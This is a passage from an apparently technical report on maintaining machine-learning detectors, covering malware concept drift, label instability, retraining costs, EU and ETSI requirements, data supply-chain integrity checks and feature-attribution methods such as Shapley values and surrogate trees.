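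A stable label can still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues found groups of engines whose labels were nearly identical, so four votes may represent fewer than four independent judgements. The team also scrambled the code of harmless programs, as software companies sometimes do to protect their work, and some engines flagged many of these programs as malicious. A detector trained on those labels could learn to treat scrambled code itself as a sign of malware.

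Pendlebury and colleagues relied on earlier evidence that VirusTotal's results settle after about a year. Zhu and colleagues found that individual engines still changed their labels after that point. Both can be true because the combined label can stay the same while individual engines' labels change.

An operator who needs to retrain next month can't wait a year for labels. The first rule in *TESSERACT* covers the dates of the apps but not the dates of their labels, so a model retrained on apps from March 2015 could learn from labels that the engines gave much later. *Trident* (2026) reports that malware writers often submit early versions to services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. The newest malware is therefore especially likely to be labelled harmless. Tests that use settled labels probably make retraining look better than it would be in use.

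### Ways to detect drift

The simplest way to detect drift is to compare the detector's current error rate with its earlier one. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), methods based on error rates are the most common, but they are of limited use for malware because they need true labels immediately. The alternatives detect changes in the incoming items.

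#### Comparing inputs

An operator can compare how often a feature appears in the training data and in new data. Suppose that 20% of the training apps request access to text messages, while 350 of this month's 1,000 apps (35%) do. If nothing had changed, the monthly share would typically differ from 20% by about 1.3 percentage points, the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000. The actual difference is 15 points, almost 12 times as large, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

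Testing features for change gets harder when there are many of them. Kan and colleagues selected 10,000 from more than two million. If an operator tests 10,000 features each month with a 1% false-alarm rate per test, about 100 will seem to have changed even when none has. A real change can also be irrelevant, because the detector may give that feature no weight. It is better to use a stricter threshold and start with the features that most affect the detector's decisions.

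#### Rejecting unfamiliar items

Transcend and its successor, Transcendent, described in the theory section, reject an item's predicted class and send the item to an expert if it is too unlike earlier items in that class. A rising number of rejections is a sign of drift that the operator can see before any labels arrive.

Pendlebury and colleagues tested a rejection method based on Transcend, with a threshold that would have rejected three quarters of the known wrong predictions. Over two years, DREBIN's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.72, while the system quarantined 10,283 apps, about one in seven. If the score leaves out the quarantined apps, as is usual for classifiers that abstain, part of the gain comes from passing hard cases to people. For MaMaDroid, rejection reduced the AUT from 0.32 to 0.28, probably because many of its mistakes looked like typical members of the wrong class, so the system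 kept them and rejected some correct predictions.

#### Naming the features that changed

A rejection doesn't tell the expert what is unusual about an item. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, built a system that also tries to answer this. It uses an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each item into a few numbers from which it can roughly reconstruct the original. The method has four steps:

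1. Train the autoencoder so that the compressed versions of items in the same class are close together and those of different classes are far apart.
2. Find the centre of each class and how far its members usually are from it.
3. Flag a new item as drifting if it is unusually far from every centre.
4. Search for a small set of features that would bring the item much closer to the nearest class if they had the values of a typical member.

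The features from the last step are the explanation. For example, an analyst might learn that a file differs from a known malware family mainly because it records the screen and contacts a new kind of server.

Yang and colleagues report that CADE detects drifting items effectively and gives meaningful explanations. Its main weakness is that the autoencoder is separate from the detector, so the autoencoder can flag a difference that doesn't affect the detector's decision, or miss a small one that does. The explanation also describes how an item differs from earlier ones, which may not be why the detector made a mistake.

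Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, built a long-run collection of Android apps with several kinds of features for each app, and found that agreement between the kinds declined over time. An operator could run detectors based on different kinds of features and investigate when they begin to disagree. Detecting the disagreement requires no labels. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes a method that trains decision trees for six malware families on successive periods and uses them to measure drift. An analyst could read the trees to find which rules changed.

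### The cost of retraining

*Trident* calls *active learning* the main technique for responding to drift. Experts periodically label a selection of new items and retrain the detector with them. In the version Kan and colleagues tested, the experts labelled the items the detector was least certain about.

| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Average per month | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, neural network |
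|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 42 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 209 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 1,049 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 4,198 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling the first 1% of apps gives nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. Both versions of *TESSERACT* cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% (42 apps) takes about half a day each month, but labelling all 4,198 takes 52 days, more than one such team can do in a month. These times depend on the sample size, since a company that receives ten times as many apps needs ten times as many labels for the same percentage.

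In the same test, Transcendent quarantined 29,391 apps and raised DREBIN's AUT only to 0.54. If an expert has to check every quarantined app, this takes nearly three times as much work as labelling 5% of new apps, for a smaller gain. But quarantining an app can stop a wrong decision immediately, while a label helps only after the next retraining. A company can get both benefits by adding the experts' verdicts on quarantined apps to the training data.

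If a company waits a year for labels to settle, its newest training data is always a year old. DREBIN's AUT fell from 0.72 in its first year to 0.51 in its second, so such a company might never get first-year performance. The larger training set would offset some of this loss. Fresh labels are more often wrong, so the company has to choose how long to wait or pay experts to check the newest items.

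### Retraining and new errors

Monthly retraining with all labels raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.79, which is the best evidence that retraining corrects drift. Its F1 on a random split of the same data, where drift can do little harm, was 0.85. Out-of-date training data therefore caused most of the decline, and retraining on new data reversed that part.

Retraining restored MaMaDroid's performance less fully. In the original two-year test, full monthly retraining brought its AUT to 0.68, well short of the 0.83 it scored on a random split. Labelling more than 25% of the new apps also did not help DREBIN, whose AUT was 0.82 whether experts labelled 25%, 50% or all of them.

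A retrained model can also have a better overall score and still make many new mistakes. Kan and colleagues retrained DREBIN on the same 2014 apps after removing enough harmless ones that malware made up 55% of the training data. The AUT over four years rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 10,409, while false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053. An operator who looked only at the AUT would have accepted almost 9,000 extra false alarms to catch about 2,800 more malicious apps.

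Zhu and colleagues found that 67% of label changes in commercial products came after an update to the engine's model, and concluded that updates were the main cause. But vendors update these engines very often, and if an engine had a new model every day, all its label changes would follow an update, whatever their cause. A comparison with days without an update would be more convincing. An update might also correct an error or add a hand-written rule, so the 67% is not the share of changes in which retraining introduced a mistake. At least 15% of the changes occurred with no change in the engine's version or update date.

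Retraining without expert labels risks reinforcing a detector's mistakes. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* mentions MORPH, which adapts a detector using *pseudo-labels*, meaning the detector's own predictions. Suppose 1,000 files from a new malware family arrive and the detector calls 600 of them harmless. If the company trains on all these predictions, most of the files will be mislabelled, and the detector will learn to miss the family. Using only confident predictions helps, unless the detector is confidently wrong. *LFreeDA* (2025) also adapts a detector without new labels. It starts with Windows malware from March to May 2024 and tests each monthly update on the following month, through to December. Testing on later data is the right approach, but half a year may be too short for gradual errors to build up.

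A model can also get worse at old tasks if engineers retrain it only on new data. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* describes MADAR, which keeps older malware in the training data by mixing typical and unusual old samples into each retraining. This takes fewer resources than training on the whole history every time.

An operator can find new errors directly by comparing the old and new models item by item. Suppose the old model makes 1,000 mistakes on 100,000 messages and the new one makes 800. The new model may have corrected 200 mistakes and added none, or corrected 700 and added 500. In the second case, the new model gets 500 messages wrong that the old one got right. If all 500 are invoices from one supplier, the update is a serious failure for that supplier despite the lower error rate.

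### An operating routine that leaves records

Lifecycle management makes this comparison part of every update. For each version of the email filter, the company stores the model with its training data, code and settings. It tests the new version and the old one on the same recent mail. It then releases the new version to a small share of mailboxes before the rest (a *staged release*) and watches for changes in the quarantine rate and complaints. It logs each decision with the version that made it, and keeps the previous version ready for a rollback.

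The version number has to identify the exact model. In 58% of the label changes that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the engine had a newer update date but the same version number. Another 3% probably occurred because servers were running different versions. An investigator whose log records only the product name could not tell these cases apart.

A staged release is good at catching common faults. If the old filter blocks 1% of genuine messages and the new one blocks 2%, the first 5,000 genuine messages should include about 100 blocked ones instead of 50, which is easy to notice. Rare faults are harder to catch. If one genuine message in 10,000 comes from a company whose mail the new filter always blocks, there is a 61% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) that the first 5,000 include none from that company.

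Rolling back to the previous model is quick when it works, and it also helps test whether the new model caused the fault, as with Exchange Online's Gmail fault in April 2025. But it restores the old model's mistakes and out-of-date training data, so the repair is usually temporary. Staff also need to practise rollbacks, since further bugs delayed Microsoft's in February 2026.

The records from this routine help with different parts of an investigation. The examples are for an email filter that has begun to block invoices.

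| Record | Question | What an investigator might learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of each decision, with version, score and threshold | When, and on which machines | Blocking began on Tuesday, only on servers running version 12 | Whether data, code or settings caused it |
| History of data, code and settings | Where in the lifecycle | Version 12 differs from version 11 in its labels and its threshold | Which of the two changes mattered |
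| Old and new models run on the same mail | Where in the lifecycle | At the same threshold, only version 12 blocks the invoices | Which labels misled the model |
| Monthly comparison of inputs | When conditions changed | Suppliers switched to a new invoice format in March | Whether the new format caused the errors |
| Origin and date of each label | Why | One team had labelled invoices under old instructions | Whether anyone did so deliberately |
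| Retirement record | Where and when | One office still used a version withdrawn in May | Why nobody there had removed it |

No single record covers all three questions. The log gives the most precise time, but finding out why usually requires examining the training data and asking the people who labelled it.

### Requirements in ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also called EN 304 223, turns much of this routine into a European standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

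| Practice | Requirement ("shall") | Recommendation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and history | Manage versions of models and data, and keep an audit trail | Log changes to prompts and other settings |
| Testing | Test systems before release and deployment | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again |
| Logging and monitoring | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for drift and unexpected behaviour, and monitor performance over time |
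| Recovery | Create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Make sure that staff can restore a known good state |
| Retirement | Securely delete the relevant data and configuration details | – |

A company can therefore meet the requirements by collecting logs that nobody analyses for drift. The standard usefully requires operators to test a recovery plan, but it only recommends having a working earlier version, which is what an operator most needs after a bad update. These choices make some sense for a security standard, which focuses mainly on attacks, and ETSI does list data drift among the reasons to analyse logs.

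ETSI's rule on retiring models could hinder an investigation. If a company deletes a model's data and settings on the day it retires the model, it may be unable to trace a failure reported a month later. Anthropic could trace its break-ins months later only because it still had the transcripts. ETSI leaves room to decide which data is "applicable", so a company can keep records for a set period before deleting them.

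### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) creates legal duties, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. These include police face searches, but generally not ordinary email filters or malware detectors. The British searches described earlier are outside the EU's jurisdiction. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

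Article 10 requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to manage how they collect, label and clean data and to examine it for bias and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires the organisations using the system to monitor how it operates, and Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use.

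These duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

Article 12 requires logs of face searches to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input pictures that led to a match, and who verified the results. An investigator could use these records to reconstruct a false match. The log need not include pictures that produced no match, so it is much less useful for finding people the system missed. It also need not record whether a match later proved correct, which the British inspectors would have needed to know to judge how well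 face searches worked.

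## Protecting the data supply chain: methods, official guidance and tests

Comparing versions of an email filter may show that its training labels have changed, but not how they changed. To find out, an investigator needs records from the *data supply chain*, which is every source, person, tool and transfer that data passes through before developers train a model on it. Most methods for protecting this chain come from computer security, where the main worry is tampering. They also catch some accidents, depending on where in the chain they happen.

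### From the source to the training run

Suppose the company is building a new training set of 60,000 messages, with 20,000 labelled by its own staff, 20,000 by an outside contractor, and the rest taken from a public collection. The first protection is to choose these sources carefully. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises buyers to consider asking for a formal certificate that data is free from known compromised material. But a contractor could honestly sign one without ever having checked its labels. To guard against accidental errors, the company would do better to read the contractor's labelling instructions and have its own staff relabel a sample.

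A *datasheet* records standard information about a dataset, such as who collected it, how they labelled it and what it leaves out. It helps most when the data is accurate but unsuitable. If the datasheet for the public collection lists English as the only language, the company can see before training that the collection won't help its Portuguese branch. The NSA warns that missing metadata (information about the data) makes the data hard to interpret. For example, if a column headed "risk" has values from 1 to 5 and no note on which end is worse, a team could guess wrong and treat the highest risks as the lowest.

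When the files arrive, the company can check that they are the ones the supplier sent. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short number, and the same file always gives the same number. A toy version might add up the positions of the letters in the alphabet, so that "harmless" gives 95 and "malicious" gives 102. If the supplier lists 95 and the company calculates 102, something changed on the way. This version is too weak for real use because "no" and "on" both give 29. Cryptographic hash functions avoid this problem. SHA-256, a common one, has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has published two different files with the same output.

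Hashes alone catch many accidents, because a failing disk or an interrupted download changes a file without changing the supplier's list of hashes. But if a faulty program rewrites a whole folder, including the list, the new hashes will match the new files.

A *digital signature* protects the list as well. The supplier signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it keeps secret. The company uses the matching public key, which anyone can have, to confirm that the list is the one the supplier signed, then recalculates the hash of each file and compares it with the list. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) describes this as the standard way to ensure integrity. A program without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a new list, but an automated program that has the key will sign the list even when the files contain errors the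 program introduced.

For large datasets, ETSI suggests *hash trees*. The company hashes each file, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left, so it has to sign only the root. Changing a file changes every hash on the path from that file to the root. A program can compare the old and new trees from the top down and find one altered message among 60,000 in 16 steps, since 2¹⁶ is 65,536. ETSI adds that a tree that follows the logical structure of the data may help with debugging. If each labelling team has its own branch, for instance, a mismatch shows whose files changed.

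*Access control* limits who can read or change the files. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires, so an engineer with read-only access can't overwrite labels by mistake. But labellers are the people most likely to mislabel a message, and access control can't prevent their mistakes because they need permission to change labels. According to ETSI, the processing stage, which includes cleaning and labelling, offers the greatest opportunity for harmful changes, whether through poisoning or human error.

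Version control stores each state of the dataset. A *lineage record* also shows how each state became the next: which files went in, who or what changed them, when, and what came out. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but not edit old ones. If someone permanently converts a file, the result becomes a new entry. An investigator could start from a wrongly labelled invoice, find that a conversion program produced it on 4 March, and check whether the earlier file's label was already wrong. The NSA accepts that companies may need to delete older material. A company could keep a deleted file's entry and hash, but these would show only that the file had existed, not what it contained.

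A *bill of materials* lists the components of a finished product. Software companies use these lists to find which of their products contain a faulty library, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If the contractor reports that its batch 12 has wrong labels, a company with 40 models can search their bills of materials to find which models used that batch. The list is much less helpful before anyone suspects the batch, because it doesn't show which component is faulty.

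The NSA recommends checking the database's certificate just before training and stopping the run if the check fails. ETSI also suggests protecting the details of the run, including the data preparation, the model's design, the settings, the random seeds and the test results. Another team could then repeat the run and compare the models. Slight differences may be harmless, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

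ETSI points out that checking the whole chain in this way amounts to repeating the machine learning. It allows for checking only some steps, but warns that a strong attacker would probably get past such a check. Spot checks work better against accidental faults, which aren't designed to evade them. If a bug affects a random 10% of the steps, checking 20 random steps will find at least one faulty step 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

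### Three invoices

Suppose three of the contractor's files are genuine invoices, so each should have the label "harmless". The contractor signs its files and sends them, and the company checks them just before training.

| File | Label at signing | Label at training | Signature check | Is the label right at training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless | Malicious | Fails | No |
| B | Malicious | Malicious | Passes | No |
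| C | Malicious | Harmless | Fails | Yes |

File A had the right label when the contractor signed it, but a faulty import program at the company changed the label. One of the contractor's labellers misread the instructions and marked files B and C as malicious before the contractor signed them. Someone at the company later corrected file C's label but didn't sign the new version.

If the company discards every file that fails the check, as the NSA advises for data downloaded from the web, it will train on only one of the three invoices, B, which has the wrong label.

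The check has worked as intended. It compares each file with the version that the contractor signed, and doesn't test whether the label is correct. File B has integrity, because nobody has altered it without authorisation, but its label is still wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) warns that checksums and signatures verify data only against its source, and don't cover changes made before the data was published. The NSA similarly notes that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, can't show on their own whether the content is true.

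The results still help an investigator find where a fault arose. File A failed, so its label changed between signing and training, and the import program is a likely cause. File B passed, so its label was already wrong when the contractor signed it. But the signature doesn't show why the label was wrong, because file B would also have passed if someone had paid the labeller to mislabel it.

The NSA recommends that whoever revises data sign the revision, which would preserve corrections such as the one in file C. File C would then pass, and the ledger would hold both labels with a signature for each. But a file would also pass if a clerk changed a right label to a wrong one and signed the change.

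### Official guidance and accidental faults

ETSI's 2021 report, reissued in January 2025 as TR 104 048 (Cadzow, 2025, *Polish presidency AI workshop*), focuses mainly on attackers and mentions accidents and human error only in passing. This affects its methods. In the 2021 edition, ETSI describes looking for poisoned items among the outliers, reasoning that poisoned data has to be unusual to have much effect. But an invoice that a clerk has mislabelled looks like any other invoice, so a search for unusual messages will probably miss it.

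The NSA covers accidents more fully. It discusses drift, missing metadata, unrepresentative samples and unintended duplicates, and recommends a remedy for each. However, it puts all of these except drift under the heading "Maliciously modified data", which could mislead an investigator who uses the guidance to classify a fault.

The Australian Signals Directorate treats low-quality or biased data as a separate risk and marks it "not an intentional attack". It recommends collecting data in a standard, documented way, then reviewing it for obvious errors, missing features and duplicates. It warns that this cleaning can introduce bias. Its advice is brief but separates accidental faults from poisoning more clearly than the other two documents do.

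The guidance also differs on how ready the tools are. The NSA tells organisations to track provenance now, while the Australian Signals Directorate describes lineage tracking as still in development and bills of materials for AI as "emerging". Both can be right because a company can already log what happens to data on its own systems, but usually can't reconstruct what happened to it before a supplier published it.

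The table compares the main measures. The examples of accidents are illustrative.

| Measure | Main purpose | An accident it can prevent or reveal | An accident it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Detect tampering | A corrupted download | A label that was wrong before signing |
| Access control | Stop intruders and limit insiders | An engineer overwriting the labels | A labeller's mistake |
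| Removing unusual items | Remove poisoned data | A file of garbled text | A wrong label on an ordinary message |
| Comparing models trained on different subsets | Find poisoned data or models | One badly labelled batch | A mistake that runs through every batch |
| Removing duplicates | Prevent skewed training | Copies of a newsletter in both training and test data | Different messages with the same wrong label |
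| Reviewing labels and metadata | Improve accuracy | Labels that contradict the instructions | A mistake in the instructions themselves |

The NSA also says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. But the speed of a change is weak evidence about intent. In one of the NSA's own examples of drift, a system that supplies the data switches from miles to kilometres, which would suddenly increase every recorded distance by about 60%. Attacks can also be gradual, and ETSI mentions some that deliberately move a model's decision boundary over time. An investigator who relied on speed could easily mistake a bad software update for an attack.

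### Whether security measures improve the data

ETSI claims that adopting security measures "will likely improve performance and transparency, and vice versa", and repeats this in its summary of the 2025 edition. The 2021 report includes no measurements to support the claim.

The claim that work on data quality helps security is easier to defend than the reverse, because reviewing labels finds wrong ones whether a clerk or an attacker is responsible. Some security measures clearly help quality too. A hash check can reveal that a download is missing 3,000 messages, and a lineage record makes the dataset's history easier to follow.

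Other security measures can make the data worse. ETSI describes a technique called *reject on negative impact*, which drops training items that noticeably reduce the model's accuracy. Suppose the contractor has marked most invoices as malicious in both the training and the test data. Adding correctly labelled invoices would lower the model's score on that test, so the technique could reject the right labels and keep the wrong ones. ETSI also mentions comparing data sources and discarding all data from those that look anomalous. The Portuguese branch's mail would look anomalous in a company that mostly writes in English, and discarding it would remove examples the filter needs.

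#### Datasets made of links

Strict hash checks can also remove good data, an effect Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets consist of web links and captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The researchers had kept the original images from a 2018 download of one such dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, and downloaded the same links again in 2023.

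| Images in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online and identical | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |

A user who kept only the images with matching hashes would lose two thirds of the dataset, mostly because images had changed rather than disappeared. Many such changes are harmless. A website may resize its images, compress them differently or upload sharper copies, and each of these changes the hash completely. This counts against ETSI's claim, although the comparison doesn't show how much less accurate a model trained on the remaining third would be.

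The new owner of one domain returned an advertisement in response to every request for an image. A model trained on a fresh download would learn to match the old captions with the advertisement. The new owner was probably trying to make money from the address, not to harm a model, but the effect on the data is the same as deliberate mislabelling. On two other domains, the registration had lapsed without a change of owner, and the images had only been re-encoded. A strict hash check would reject the changed images from all three domains.

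Carlini and colleagues also compared three versions of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 408 million links. They no longer had the original images, so they used numerical summaries of what each picture shows. By this measure, 175 million images had changed by April 2022, five months after the first version, and 183 million had changed by August. If images were changing at a steady rate, the August figure should have been about 315 million. Many of the early "changes" may therefore reflect small differences in how each download was processed, not changes on the websites. The team looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

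A *perceptual hash* changes little when a picture changes little, so a check based on it would keep a resized image and reject the advertisement. It protects poorly against attackers, who can alter an image while keeping the hash nearly the same, but this matters much less when the concern is accidental change. A company could store both kinds of hash, using the strict one to identify the exact file it trained on and the perceptual one to decide which changed files a person should look at first.

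Lost links can do more harm in security data, because malicious pages usually disappear faster than genuine ones. Suppose a dataset lists 10,000 phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, and 10,000 genuine login pages. A year later, only 500 of the phishing pages and 8,000 of the genuine ones can still be downloaded, so the share of phishing has fallen from 50% to about 6%. Even if every remaining file passes its hash check, a model trained on the new download could behave very differently from one trained on the original.

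To find out whether a security measure improves its data, a company would have to compare the data's quality before and after adopting the measure. A separate ETSI report, TR 104 180, could help with this. The report defines 18 data quality metrics and gives a mathematical method for each, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches data quality metrics framework standard*.

### Treating each component separately

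ETSI holds that people can assess data and models like any other system component. Sherman (2025) puts more emphasis on how the components differ. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, written for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, he warns against a "one-size-fits-all" approach and divides the supply chain's data into seven components that may need different protection: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, application programming interfaces (APIs) and software development kits (SDKs).

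The disagreement is limited, because Sherman agrees that existing practices such as encryption and access control already cover many of the risks. But he thinks poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in models need new measures. His main concerns are theft, leaks and exploitation, although he suggests in a footnote that better documentation might also help a company deal with accidental failures and human errors.

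His division is useful for accidents because a check that is enough for one component can miss faults in another. *Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. When a company deploys a model, it mainly wants to know whether the weights are exactly the ones it tested, and a hash is enough to show this. For training data, someone also has to check the labels. Test data has to be separate from the training data, and a valid signature doesn't show that it is. An API passes data between programs, so hashing the stored files won't reveal that it cuts off every message after the first page.

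Checking components one at a time can miss faults in the connections between them. In the earlier example, where a programmer swapped a server's input columns, the training data and the weights could both pass every check. The mistake would show up only if someone had recorded the column order the model required and compared it with the order it received. A company that follows Sherman's approach should therefore record what each component requires from the others.

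### How often people keep and check the records

These protections work only if people use them. Carlini and colleagues examined 13 image datasets. Before they intervened, only FaceScrub and PubFig had cryptographic hashes of the images, and PubFig had added them only in a later version. The team then looked at the six most popular download programs for each of these two datasets. Only one program per dataset could check the hashes, and only FaceScrub's did so by default. The other ten programs gave no warning if an image had changed, even though the hashes needed to detect the change were available.

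After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six more datasets included hashes, but three datasets released after the first version of the paper had none. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they recorded. Changing one widely used tool can therefore give more protection than adding hashes that nobody checks.

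Written records can also be missing or wrong. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of public datasets, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licences, the legal terms for using a dataset, more than 70% of the time and had an error rate above 50%. A wrong licence won't make a filter block invoices, but a licence is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so the result gives little reason to expect good records of who labelled each item and under which instructions. Signing the existing records would not help, because a signature preserves whatever was recorded, including mistakes.

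Companies may also know little about the AI systems they buy. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal and GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at Oxford University, surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop. Of the participants, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, which is 14 people if all 18 answered. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about half to over 90%, and people who attend a workshop on supply chains are not a random sample. The figure also covers visibility in general, so it doesn't show how many organisations sign their models or keep bills of materials.

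In the same paper, 28% of participants' organisations had changed suppliers because of problems with trust or compliance. Changing suppliers could make later failures harder to trace, because the old supplier may hold the only lineage records for data that the company still uses. A company can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the supplier to provide a copy of the records along with the data.

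### Whether records shorten the search for a cause

For tracing failures, the most important untested assumption in the guidance is that provenance records help investigators find the source of a fault. The NSA expects provenance tracking to help identify the source of maliciously modified data, and it is reasonable to expect the same for accidents, but neither the NSA nor ETSI reports a trial in which investigators found a fault faster with these records than without them.

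Records could save time in tracing a fault. Suppose a training set has 64 batches, and wrong labels in one of them make the filter block invoices. Without records, an engineer could leave out half the batches, retrain the model and check whether the fault remains, then repeat this with the half that contains the fault. Finding the batch this way takes six rounds of retraining, since 2⁶ = 64.

Now suppose that the lineage records point to one suspicious batch, and the engineer leaves that batch out first. If the records are right, one round is enough. If they are wrong, the engineer has wasted a round and still needs six more. When the records point to the right batch with probability *p*, the average number of rounds is

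*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 7 = 7 − 6*p*.

If the records are right half the time, the average falls from six rounds to four. They save retraining whenever they are right more than one time in six, so even unreliable records can be worth consulting. However, the calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the records and the time needed to read them. It also assumes that only one batch is at fault. If the contractor gave every team the same wrong instructions, leaving out one batch would change very little, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the labels were fine.

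A trial could replace these assumptions with measurements. Researchers could plant known faults in copies of a training pipeline, such as a mislabelled batch, a faulty import program and two swapped columns. All the engineers diagnosing the faults would receive the data, the code and the model, but only half would also receive detailed lineage records. The researchers would compare how long each group took and how often it identified the right cause. The trial should include some faults that the records don't cover, because engineers may spend too long searching the records for a cause that isn't there.

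## Explaining model decisions: methods and controlled tests

Data records can lead an engineer to a suspicious batch. Explanation methods are meant to show what a model learned from that batch, which the records don't. *Feature attribution* estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate a complex one so that people can read it. Language models can also write out reasons for their answers. Researchers have tested how well each kind of explanation matches what the model does.

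### Sharing out a score

Suppose a detector uses two features to score each network packet from 0 (harmless) to 1 (attack). One is the payload, the content the packet carries. The other is the time-to-live, a counter that the sender sets and each router reduces by one. Operating systems start the counter at different values, so it gives a clue to which machine sent the packet. If every attack in the training data came from one laboratory computer, the counter may simply identify that computer.

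| Features the detector can use | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Time-to-live only | 0.70 |
| Payload only | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The time-to-live adds 0.60 to the score if it comes first and 0.70 if it comes after the payload. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, averages a feature's contribution over every possible order. If there are *n* features and *v*(*S*) is the score when the detector can use only the features in the set *S*, then the share of feature *i* is

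φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features, each order counts for half:

- time-to-live: ½ × (0.70 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.65
- payload: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.15

The shares add up to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90, and the time-to-live accounts for 81% of that rise. An analyst who knows how the laboratory produced its attacks would recognise the time-to-live as a likely shortcut, but others might take it for a genuine sign of attack, because the shares would be the same in either case.

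A real model usually needs a value for every feature, so software "removes" a feature by substituting values from other items. The result depends on which items are used. If they all came from the same laboratory computer, the substitute time-to-live would be almost the same as the original, and the feature's share would be close to zero even though the detector relied on it.

Computing exact Shapley values also takes too long for most models, because the number of sets of features doubles with each added feature and reaches about a million with twenty. SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, therefore estimates them.

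Features that carry the same information share the credit, which can hide a shortcut. If ten header fields all reveal the laboratory computer, and any one of them is enough to raise the score by 0.60, each gets a share of 0.06. A payload feature that adds only 0.10 would then rank first, with the shortcut spread over the ten places below it.

Other methods define credit differently and can rank the same features in a different order. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that adds 0.9 to the predicted chance of an attack if traffic is above 7 on a scale of 10, and up to 0.1 for recent attacks. When traffic is at 9, a small change in it does not change the prediction. A method based on slopes therefore gives traffic no credit and ranks recent attacks first, although a drop in traffic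 from 9 to 5 would lower the prediction by 0.9.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the explanation. This works if the model is roughly linear near that input. LEMNA, designed for security models, fits a mixture of several weighted sums, so it can follow a more uneven decision boundary. It also encourages neighbouring features, such as adjacent bytes in a program, to have similar weights.

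### Copying a model into a small tree

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP mainly explain single decisions. An engineer who wants to know how a detector works overall can train a surrogate. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a system called Trustee that turns any model into a small decision tree. It works as follows:

1. Run the training data through the model and record the model's outputs as labels.
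2. Train a tree on a random part of the data, typically 30%, after setting some of that part aside for testing.
3. Find the test items on which the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data again with the model's labels, so that later trees give them more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree that best matches the model.
5. Prune this tree to the *k* branches that handle the most items, usually about ten.
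6. Repeat the whole process about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most often with the others.

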